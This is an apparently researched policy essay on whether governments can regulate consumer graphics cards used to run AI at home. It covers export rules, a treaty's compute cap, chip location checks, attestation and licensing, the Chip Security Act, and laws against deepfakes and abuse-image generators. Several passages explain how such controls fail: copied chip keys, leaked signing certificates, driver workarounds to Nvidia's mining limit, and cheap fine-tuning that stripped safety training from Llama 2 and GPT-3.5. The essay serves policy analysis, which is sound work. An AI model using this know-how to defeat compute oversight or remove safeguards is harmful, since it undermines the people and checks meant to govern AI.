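American law restricts the fastest gaming cards only when someone exports them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. It revised the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the revision closed a loophole for less powerful AI chips. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new licence requirement covered the RTX 4090, then its top gaming card, as well as data-centre chips such as the H100.

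The rule measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The threshold that matters for gaming cards is 4,800. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, the RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300 and the newer RTX 5090 about 6,700.

The government did not treat gaming cards as urgent. In October 2023 it immediately applied the controls to Nvidia data-centre products that scored 4,800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023), but the RTX 4090 had until 17 November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 4090 Subject to China Export Restrictions Starting November 17* (2023) called the card a "perhaps unintended casualty".

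Nvidia responded by making slightly slower cards for China. The RTX 4090 D scores about 4,700 and the RTX 5090 D about 4,750, both just under the limit. But the RTX 5090 D, as first released, kept the original's 32 gigabytes of memory and its memory speed. Running models at home depends mainly on memory, so the Chinese version could do it about as well as the original. A limit on arithmetic speed may slow down training, but it does little to restrict local inference. Later in 2025, Nvidia released a version with 24 gigabytes.

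Exporters also have an easier route for consumer products. They can send some controlled chips to China under a licence exception described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* (November 2024 version). The exception does not cover the most powerful data-centre chips. Exporters must first notify the government, and the bureau asks for documents that show whether the product is for data centres or consumers, according to its *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*.

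The government has since relaxed its policy on some much faster chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider licences for China case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and its memory speed is also below a set limit. A score of 21,000 is about three times that of an RTX 5090.

The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is mainly about data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power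 over the internet was not an export.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). About 1,800 RTX 5090s would reach that threshold.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will pass chips on to other countries. Top gaming cards share an export classification with these chips, so a distributor in Brazil may have to check whether it needs a licence or qualifies for an exception.

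None of these rules apply to Americans who buy a card at home. They need no licence, no government register lists them, and they can buy as many cards as they can afford. Even the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on advanced chips, uses export classifications to define which chips it covers, according to PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high-end GPUs*.

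### Licences and registers for buyers

A government could require a licence to buy a powerful card, but it would first have to decide which cards count as powerful. The export line of 4,800 would exempt the RTX 3090, which scores only about 2,300 but has the 24 gigabytes of memory needed to run Qwen3.8-27B. If the government set the line at 24 gigabytes instead, it would also have to decide how to treat laptops and small desktops whose processors share memory with the graphics chip. Many people buy these computers for office work.

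The administrative work might be manageable. At 15 minutes per application, processing 47 million sales a year worldwide would take about 12 million hours, or some 6,500 full-time staff. But officials would learn very little, because nearly all applicants would say they wanted to play games, and few would be lying. Officials could refuse people convicted of making child abuse images, but courts in many countries can already restrict such people's use of computers.

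A register has a similar weakness, because it records who owns a card and not how it is used. Suppose that 100 million people owned suitable cards and 10,000 of them used one for a serious crime. One in 10,000 names on the register would then belong to an offender. The register would also miss every card people already owned unless they came forward, and it would become outdated whenever someone sold a card privately without reporting it.

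It would be more useful to record only large purchases. Shops could report anyone who bought, for example, 20 or more powerful cards within a year. That would leave almost every household alone and still help to reveal anyone assembling a small data centre. Film studios and internet cafés would have to fill in a form, and a determined buyer could split an order among several shops. Even so, this is the only rule on buyers that seems likely to be worthwhile, though it would do nothing about harms that need just one card.

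### A cap on ownership

The strictest proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

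To enforce those limits, the treaty would also ban anyone from keeping a group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the drafters chose the number partly because very few individuals own that much computing power.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute, suggests a lower limit of eight of the most advanced graphics chips of 2024.

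The treaty has no exemption for gaming hardware. Its definition of an AI chip can include products that were not made for AI but work well for it. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if a very fast connection links them, or if they work together on a task. Read literally, these rules would cover an esports hall with 40 high-end gaming computers. They would also cover 40 strangers who each lent one card to a pooled training project, even though none of them came near the cap alone.

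### How many gaming cards the cap allows

The treaty sets the cap at 253,184 TPP or 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, and a group that exceeds either figure is over the limit. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. That assumes a shortcut that skips half the calculations, which TPP does not count, so the usable figure is 1,676 trillion. The card's score is therefore 1,676 × 4 = 6,704, and the two limits work out as follows:

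by speed: 253,184 ÷ 6,704 ≈ 37.8, so 37 cards

by memory: 1,280 ÷ 32 = 40 cards

The table repeats the calculation for other hardware, using Nvidia's published specifications. The lower number in each row is the one that applies.

| Hardware | Memory | TPP | Most allowed by speed | Most allowed by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 6,704 | 37 | 40 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 5,285 | 47 | 53 |
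| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 2,272 | 111 | 53 |
| DGX Spark, a small AI desktop | 128 GB | 2,000 | 126 | 10 |

The speed limit determines how many of the newest gaming cards a person could own, while the memory limit determines the number for older cards. The two limits differ most for the DGX Spark, which has a lot of memory but a fairly slow chip. A person could own 126 of them under the speed limit alone, but the memory limit allows only 10.

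TPP also overstates how well gaming cards compare with the H100 for common training work, because it uses each chip's best-case performance. Developers often train models by multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding up the results at 32 bits. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at about 210 trillion operations a second for this and the H100 at 989 trillion. On that measure, 16 H100s equal about 75 RTX 5090s, roughly twice as many as the treaty would allow.

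The book's limit is harder to convert into RTX 5090s because it does not name a chip. Eight H100s are as fast as 18 RTX 5090s, but eight of Nvidia's B200s, which began to reach customers around the end of 2024, are as fast as 42.

Under any of these readings, a household with one or two cards is far below the cap. Thirty-seven RTX 5090s would cost about $185,000 at recent prices and draw 21 kilowatts, as much as about 18 average American homes. The cap is meant to make illegal training slow. If each card sustained 8 × 10¹³ operations a second, the 37 cards would need about 39 days to reach the treaty's monitoring threshold and almost 11 years to reach the prohibited level.

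The treaty would affect home users mainly through the models they could download. They could keep the models they already had, and fine-tuning at home would stay far below the monitoring threshold. But a developer training a new 27-billion-weight model on 36 trillion tokens, the number Alibaba used for Qwen3, would need about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly six times the level at which training would be prohibited.

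### Whether home computers can stay exempt

Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing and non-AI computing from any controls on hardware. They worry about privacy and about how much power such controls could give to whoever runs them. They accept that a small specialised model could still be dangerous, but want governments to deal with that risk by other means.

Scher and colleagues also want to exempt home computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor them and consider it morally undesirable to try. But they argue that the exemption cannot last if AI research continues. By the estimate they use, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. To keep the same level of safety, a government would have to divide the cap by three each year. A cap of 37 RTX 5090s would fall to 12 after one year, 4 after two and 1 after three. With the sixfold yearly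 efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would fall to a single card in about two years.

The treaty would therefore restrict both hardware and research into better training methods. Its drafters call this regrettable but necessary, since otherwise "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous".

The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that efficiency gains carry over from large clusters to a handful of gaming cards. The other is that 16 H100s is about the right place to start, though the drafters say nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. If the true danger point is a thousand times higher, home computers would take about six more years to reach it at the slower rate and four at the faster one.

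Better methods also help data centres, so defenders should stay ahead of criminals. This offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks a single superintelligent system could kill everyone even if a better one existed elsewhere.

If the cap fell to one card, visiting every owner annually would take about 219,000 inspectors. This assumes that each of the 193 million cards in use is in a different home and that an inspector visits four homes a day, or about 880 a year. In most homes, they would find a computer used for games. Electricity records can help find 37 cards in a garage, but they cannot identify a single card in a bedroom.

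Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research they want to restrict. Monitoring those people would be far cheaper than monitoring every gamer and would intrude on fewer people, though it would also hold back useful science. Restricting research is therefore more practical than restricting graphics cards for anyone who accepts the danger they describe.

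Neither policy would help if a developer had already published a model that was dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty focuses on training and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. A cap of 16 H100s would stop unmonitored owners from running Kimi K3, but only because the model's 1,400 gigabytes happen to exceed the memory limit. Any cap that still let people own a gaming card would let them run a model that fits on one.

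## Controls built into chips, drivers and operating systems

A control inside a computer could still stop the computer's owner from running a model. A manufacturer could build the control into the chip, the chip's firmware (the built-in program that starts and manages it), the driver that passes work from other programs to the chip, or the operating system.

Most hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are controls built into chips and firmware, are designed for data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 of them on a scale from speculative to ready to use. The mechanisms an international AI treaty would need most, such as an on-chip meter that counts computation, are the least developed.

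### What a chip can observe

A graphics chip receives numbers and instructions for combining them. To run a language model, it mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. It also does this in many games, because Nvidia's DLSS feature uses a neural network to sharpen the picture. Training a model, answering questions with it and drawing a game use memory and power in different ways, so a monitor on the chip could probably distinguish them roughly.

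The law, however, is usually concerned with content. If one person asks a model how a vaccine works and another asks it for help making a pathogen more infectious, the chip performs the same kinds of operations for both, on different numbers. To distinguish the requests, the computer would have to turn the numbers back into text and run a classifier on it, as hosted services do. That would require a second model on the owner's machine, and the owner would have ample opportunity to remove that model. Proposals to make 3D printers block gun parts face a similar difficulty.

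The amount of computation is a poor guide too. A model with 27 billion weights performs about two operations per weight for each token, or 5.4 × 10¹⁰. Suppose a game keeps a card busy at 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, a quarter of the rate assumed earlier for training. Three hours of play then takes

2 × 10¹³ × 10,800 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁷ operations,

which is enough to generate about 4 million tokens, or 30 long books. Fine-tuning can be just as hard to spot. The hour of training that removed most of Llama 2's refusals would take at most 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations on this card, about as many as four hours of play.

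### Location checks

A location check sets a limit on how far a chip can be from a known point. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key that proves its identity, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres is at most

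*d* ≤ 300 × *t* ÷ 2 = 150 × *t*.

Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a company in Malaysia, and a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending it a request. The chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server, because signals cannot travel faster than light. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. The true distance is usually well below the limit, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

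A location check fails if someone copies the chip's secret key to a machine near the server. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports the criticism that smugglers could fool such checks with proxies or artificial delays. But a delay can only make a chip seem farther from the server, so it cannot make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill of that name, says that timing a chip's reply to a server can locate it to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). That precision requires a nearby server and a fast connection. Home broadband is slower, and a reply after 15 milliseconds would place a card only within 2,250 kilometres of the server. A circle of that radius around Chicago includes Havana. Even an exact address would reveal nothing about the AI model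 running on a gaming card, since the buyer is entitled to keep the card at home.

### Licences that expire

A chip with an expiring licence works at full speed only while the licence is valid. The manufacturer or a regulator signs a digital licence that names one chip and sets an allowance of time or computation. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and slows or stops when the allowance runs out. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that this can work offline, because the owner can bring the next licence to the machine by hand.

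A valid licence on a home computer would show that somebody had approved the card for another period, but not how the card had been used in the last one. The figures above suggest that an allowance large enough for a keen gamer would also cover almost any private AI use. An authority could refuse to renew the licence of a person convicted of making abuse images, which it could not do with only a register of owners. But every other owner would also depend on the licensing service, and a failure there could disable millions of computers whose owners had done nothing wrong.

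### Limits on linking chips

Training a large model requires many chips that exchange data quickly, so a manufacturer could hinder it by limiting how fast its chips communicate with each other. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND described a version in which each chip can exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips. The first American chip controls, in October 2022, also used communication speed as one test of which chips to restrict. Nvidia responded with a version of its A100 chip for China that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and the government dropped the test a year later.

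Gaming cards already have slow links. The RTX 5090 lacks the connector that Nvidia uses in data centres and sends data through the computer's ordinary expansion slot, at about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction. This slows training but hardly affects someone running a finished model.

A user can split a model with 32 billion weights across two cards by putting the first half of its layers on one and the second half on the other. For each token, the first card sends the second only about 5,000 numbers, or 10 kilobytes at 16 bits each. At 60 tokens a second, that is 0.6 megabytes a second, less than many people use to stream a film. A limit on data transfer between cards that was strict enough to prevent this would make them useless for most other shared work, and it would not affect models that fit on one card.

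### Attestation

Attestation comes closest to showing what a computer is running. The manufacturer places a secret key in each chip. As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it. An outside verifier sends a random number, which the chip signs together with the hashes so that the owner can't replay an old answer. The verifier compares the hashes with those of approved software. If the system also hashes model weights, the verifier can confirm that a particular model is loaded.

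Checking a model's hash works well for recognising approved models but badly for forbidden ones, because changing a single weight produces a new hash. To block forbidden models, a regulator would have to reject everything not on the approved list, including a student's own small model and every fine-tuned version that a hospital or hobbyist made. A general-purpose computer would then work much like a games console, on which the manufacturer decides what may run.

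Attestation also works as a control only if the verifier can withhold something the user wants. Riot Games, for example, requires people who play its online game *Valorant* on Windows 11 to turn on security features that check how the computer started. Players comply because they want access to Riot's servers. Someone who runs a model offline doesn't need access to a server and can ignore a request for attestation.

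Consumer hardware is also less ready for built-in controls. Nvidia offers attested, protected computing on data-centre chips such as the H100, but not on its gaming cards. Ordinary processors can run small models in a protected area, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites tests in which graphics chips were on average about 12 times faster.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Manufacturers have tried this kind of control on consumer cards once on a large scale. In early 2021, so many people were buying gaming cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency they could earn by repeating a particular calculation, that gamers could not find cards in shops. In response, Nvidia released the RTX 3060 that February with a limit that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed, and it sold separate products for miners. In May, it extended the limit to new versions of several faster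 cards.

The limit worked at first. Reviewers who tested the RTX 3060 found that its mining speed started at more than 40 million calculations a second and soon dropped to about half that, while games ran normally. The limit did much less to lower the price gamers paid. The card had a list price of $329 but often sold for about twice as much during 2021, partly because chips were scarce for reasons other than mining. Miners could also switch to some other currencies that the limit did not affect.

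In March 2021, Nvidia published a test driver that mistakenly left out the limit on Ethereum mining. By August, mining software could run the restricted cards at about 70 per cent of their full mining speed, and by May 2022 it could run them at full speed. The limit on most of the cards had lasted about a year. Ethereum stopped using graphics cards that September, which ended the dispute.

Nvidia had several advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It designed the chip, the firmware and the driver. Its mining limit also had to recognise only one well-known calculation that hardly changed, whereas AI models come in many designs that change every few months. A government could demand a stronger control, built into the silicon from the start, which might last more than a year. But once somebody defeated the mining limit in software, other owners only had to download the workaround.

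### Why an owner at home is hard to control

A company that rents out thousands of AI chips has a supply contract, employees who might report violations, and a business to lose. It also needs software updates and replacement parts, and an inspector can visit its building. The owner of one gaming card has few of these ties and can open the computer, disconnect it from the internet and try to alter the hardware as often as they like without anyone noticing.

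Someone with physical access to a chip can defeat even strong protections. In October 2025, American researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. Both manufacturers exclude physical attacks of this kind from the protection they promise. Data centres can use guards and cameras to prevent such attacks, but in a home the person with physical access is the owner, whom the control is meant to stop.

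*The Open-Weight Paradox* favours FlexHEG, a proposal to put each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforces the rules. This might suit a data-centre chip that trained staff install and maintain. On a gaming card, the enclosure would have to withstand years of dust, heat and amateur repairs without registering them as tampering, because a false alarm could ruin a $5,000 purchase.

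Consumer devices can be hard to break into. Microsoft's Xbox One console, released in 2013, resisted piracy for more than ten years. But Microsoft controlled all its hardware and approved all its software, whereas people buy gaming computers partly because they can change both.

Stolen keys can defeat a scheme on many machines at once. If an attacker copies one chip's secret key, other machines can pose as that chip until the verifier notices and blocks the key. If the attacker obtains the key the manufacturer uses to sign licences or updates, forged ones will look genuine. In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and demanded, among other things, that it remove the mining limit. The group leaked two of Nvidia's signing certificates, and within days criminals were using them to disguise malware as Nvidia software.

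Old cards would remain outside any new scheme. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that governments phased out leaded petrol and ozone-damaging chemicals gradually by setting standards for new products, and that they could take the same approach to AI chips. The comparison is fair for data centres, whose owners replace chips to save electricity and keep up with competitors. It is weaker for homes because an old graphics card such as the RTX 3090, unlike an old car, can do more each year as better models are released that run on it.

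If a card keeps working offline, its owner can disconnect it and run anything. Slowing the card down after a missed check-in would also penalize people with poor connections and those who keep a computer offline to protect confidential work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests periodic renewal as a compromise, but a monthly renewal wouldn't show what the chip ran between renewals unless the chip also kept a log.

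### The Chip Security Act

Congress's main attempt to require any of these mechanisms is a bill against chip smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. In 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It would not have required the start-up lock. The bill would also have ordered a study of further measures, including ways to verify what a chip was computing and to change how illegally acquired chips worked.

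Later versions gave manufacturers more choice and more time. In July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) added on-site audits and written certifications as alternatives to signal checks. In August, a version for the annual defence bill extended the deadline to a year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

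The text was much narrower by June 2026, when Representative Bill Huizenga offered it as an amendment to the House defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require the Commerce Department first to study the available mechanisms and their costs, then to issue a final rule within a year. The study requirement no longer mentioned verifying what a chip computes.

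Commentators disagree about whether the bill covers gaming cards. Tom's Hardware wrote before the March vote that the bill would force manufacturers to add tracking to high-end gaming chips, while CSIS wrote that the draft explicitly excluded consumer hardware. The 2025 text as introduced supports Tom's Hardware's reading, because it covered every product in certain export classes, which include the fastest gaming cards, and had no exception for consumer products.

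The June 2026 text supports CSIS. It covers similar export classes but excludes chips and products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". Gaming cards such as the RTX 5090 are therefore not covered, even when exported. A separate clause states that nothing in the bill directs the department to apply its requirements to products inside the United States. The AI Overwatch Act, a related U.S. Senate bill, has the same data-centre exclusion. Because the test is how a company designs and markets a chip, gaming cards would apparently be exempt even if someone filled a data centre with them.

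The bill was not law in early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to include it in their version of the defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, described it as still under negotiation in November. Rehman also criticised it for requiring only "periodic" inspections, which gives a company time to move smuggled chips before inspectors arrive. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills on 3 December to restrict chip sales to China, and that committee members want them in the defence package.

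### Nvidia's objection and the replies

Nvidia objected to built-in controls in August 2025 under the slogan "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. The company argued that any such feature would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. It compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a failed American plan from the 1990s for encryption with built-in government access.

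Nvidia also worries, reasonably, that foreign customers will not buy chips they distrust. CSIS notes that Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reject Nvidia's fears about location checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says a check could run as ordinary software under the owner's control, would reveal only a rough location, and could not read data or slow the chip. Nvidia's customers already collect more detailed information about each chip, including its temperature and power use. The cost also seems modest. Transformer cites estimates of under $1 million for the firmware update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 landmark servers, or at most $12.5 million a year.

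The Action Fund overstates the bill's effect when it says the bill forbids kill switches. The June 2026 text does not require kill switches or direct the Commerce Department to do so, but it does not ban them either, and another clause preserves any other powers the department already has.

The claim that tracking is impractical has become much weaker. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately agreed that they could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia will now require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its software to verify the identity and location of its products (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas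 AI chips*, 2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, once denied any evidence of smuggling but told senators on 3 December that it was happening (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

These replies are convincing for data-centre chips but not for home computers. A location check is fairly harmless because it cannot see what a chip computes or stop it from working. A control that blocked forbidden models would need at least one of those powers over many millions of privately owned machines. Nvidia's security objection would then be strongest, because anyone who stole the signing key could disable or spy on all of them.

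### Duties on operating systems

An operating system has access to more information about what people do than a graphics chip does, because it handles the files they store, the programs they open and the text they type. A few companies, mainly Microsoft, Apple and Google, supply the systems that most people use, so a law can reach those companies fairly easily.

California has already placed a duty on operating system companies, though for children's safety rather than to regulate AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1043 in October 2025, and as signed it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The company must ask for the user's age or date of birth when someone sets up an account on a device. The system then sorts the user into one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. When a user downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the user's age group, and the law treats the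 developer as knowing it.

A parent enters the child's age and the law does not require an identity document, so a child who sets up the account can lie. The signal gives apps an age range instead of a birth date, which limits how much they learn. The state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one.

An age signal from the operating system could help a local AI program choose safer settings for a child, so a parent would not have to configure a chat program separately on a family computer. But a file of weights is not an app and cannot check a user's age, and a user can alter an open-source program to ignore the signal. AB 1043 also defines an operating system provider broadly enough to raise doubts about how the law applies to Linux, a free system that volunteers and companies publish in hundreds of versions.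 Some versions have no user accounts with a central company and nobody who could easily pay a fine.

A stronger law could require operating systems to block listed models, much as they block known malware. This would stop some casual users without requiring new chips. But like scanning phones for illegal images, it would make the owner's computer inspect private files for the state. Fine-tuned copies would not match a list of exact files, and objectors could install a version of Linux without the check. Many people who run models at home already use Linux, so the rule would miss much of its target group from the start.

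### Hardware controls instead of limits on weights

*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes the fullest recent case for controlling hardware instead of restricting the publication of weights. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those countries have regions with graphics chips, so organisations elsewhere often depend on open-weight models to build their own AI. The paper argues that if governments cut off access to these models without offering an alternative, many users will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unofficial copies, which are harder for authorities to observe.

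The paper then argues that restricting weights leaves an important weakness. Researchers removed much of the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. MacCarthy makes a similar point about closed models. In both cases, the hosting company can watch for such fine-tuning and stop it.

As a starting point, the paper proposes three rules for new hardware:

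1. Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set amount of computation.
2. The most capable models would run only on attested machines, which would prevent unauthorised copies.
3. Chips would report at regular intervals that they were complying, and would lose some functions if they failed to do so.

The first rule makes sense for data centres but would hardly affect home users, whose fine-tuning falls far below any likely threshold. The second is difficult to reconcile with open weights. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy it to an older chip that doesn't enforce the rule, so the rule can restrict only models whose weights are protected from the start. It would also exempt most models that fit on a gaming card, because training them takes too little computation. Lawmakers could apply the third to home computers, but a compliance report has little value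 when the other two rules place no requirements on the machine.

The paper also suggests limiting how much computation a chip may perform for unattested software. At home, a limit low enough to prevent an hour of harmful fine-tuning would also interrupt an evening of gaming, unless the chip could reliably recognise the game. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes slowing AI work gradually instead of shutting down the whole chip. A mistaken intervention would then do less damage, but someone would still have to decide when to intervene, and nobody has the information to make that decision for a home computer.

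*The Open-Weight Paradox* answers such doubts by comparing hardware controls to door locks, which are worth having even though they do not prevent every burglary. The comparison suits gaming cards less well than data centres. An attacker has to defeat each data centre's protection separately, but one person who defeats the control on a gaming card can publish a program that defeats it on every card of that model.

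## Rules on the user and the search of the home

A law can also regulate the person who uses the computer instead of the computer itself. Such a law works without help from chip manufacturers, and nobody can defeat it by downloading a program. But the police have to learn of an offence before a court can punish it, and someone who runs a model at home does little that the police would notice.

### Offences of use

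Most of the harm people could do with a local model is already criminal. Someone who cheats a pensioner with a cloned voice commits fraud, and someone who breaks into a company's network commits the same crime with or without AI. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the offender used a model, so these laws apply at home as they do anywhere else.

AI-specific duties tend not to cover private use. The EU AI Act's duties on deployers do not apply to people who use an AI system for a purely personal, non-professional activity. A company that publishes a deepfake generally has to disclose that AI made it, but a hobbyist who makes one for amusement does not. The exemption depends on the activity, not the hardware, so a freelance designer who uses AI on a gaming card to make a client's advertisement counts as a deployer. European data protection law has a similar exemption for household activities,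 but in 2003 the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply it to a Swedish woman who had posted details about fellow church volunteers on a public website.

These exemptions do little to reduce safety, because nobody could enforce a labelling duty at home. Lawmakers have been more willing to punish private use that wrongs a particular person. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without that person's consent, even if the creator never shows it to anyone. The victim usually does not know about the image, so the police will mostly find it while investigating something else.

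### Offences of sharing

The main American law on sexual deepfakes applies only once a picture leaves the home. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" certain intimate images through an online service, a term the Congressional Research Service describes as covering most apps and websites. The law covers both real photographs and "digital forgeries" of identifiable people.

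For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended or caused psychological, financial or reputational harm. The offence excludes pictures on matters of public concern and anything the person willingly exposed in public. For a forgery of a minor, prosecutors need only show that the publisher meant to humiliate or harass the child or to arouse someone sexually. Platforms must also remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows.

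Someone who makes a fake of a neighbour on a gaming card breaks this law only by posting it, and the victim can take the post to the police as evidence. A 2024 EU directive has a similar limit. It gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making sexual deepfakes of people without their consent and then releasing them to the public.

Enforcing a sharing offence does not require inspecting private computers, and sharing causes much of the harm. But enforcement comes too late to spare the victim, because copies may have spread before anyone complains.

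### Britain's offence of possessing an image generator

Britain has criminalised possession of the model itself. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a "CSA (child sexual abuse) image-generator". The term means anything "made or adapted for use for creating" such images, or for facilitating their creation. It can be a program, a service or electronic information, which would include a file of model weights. The maximum sentence is five years.

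The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026, when the official text still marked it as prospective throughout the United Kingdom. Data Law's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 New Offences*, a course for lawyers, explains that ministers are bringing the Act into force in stages. Some offences took effect on 29 June, and many others still needed further regulations. In the meantime, prosecutors can act against the images themselves under older laws that have covered realistic computer-made pictures since the 1990s.

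The new offence extends criminal liability to people who have an adapted model but have deleted or hidden the pictures, and to suppliers who train adapted models for others and may never keep an image. The small LoRA files that the Internet Watch Foundation found on a dark web forum, some of which reproduce the faces of known victims, fit the definition closely.

The new offence probably does not cover an ordinary image model. Nobody made Stable Diffusion to produce sexual images of children, so a person who merely has a copy should be safe, even though someone else could misuse the same file. This protects many artists and hobbyists, but it also means a skilled offender could keep a general model and a list of prompts without committing the offence. The hardest cases will involve models adapted for adult pornography that also produce sexual images of children. Prosecutors may have to rely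 on the training pictures, the file's name or the way its maker advertised it.

The Act also puts the burden of proving a defence on people who come across such a file by accident. They can escape conviction by proving either that the file arrived unrequested and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Someone who downloads a bundle of fifty style files, one of them illegal, would have to rely on the second defence. Safety researchers need official permission. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, ministers can allow organisations to hold image generators for purposes such as testing what the generators can do.

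Websites get more protection. A site that stores users' files commits no offence if it did not know one was an image generator and removes it promptly after finding out. A host loses that protection if it ignores a warning, so the police and charities can get illegal models taken down without prosecuting anyone.

This kind of offence works because a model trained to produce abuse images of a particular child has no innocent use. A similar offence would be much harder to write for biology or hacking, because doctors and network engineers use the same skills. A law could target versions that someone had fine-tuned for weapons work, but a ban on every model able to give dangerous help could criminalise people who downloaded one to summarise their email.

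### Images that never leave the house

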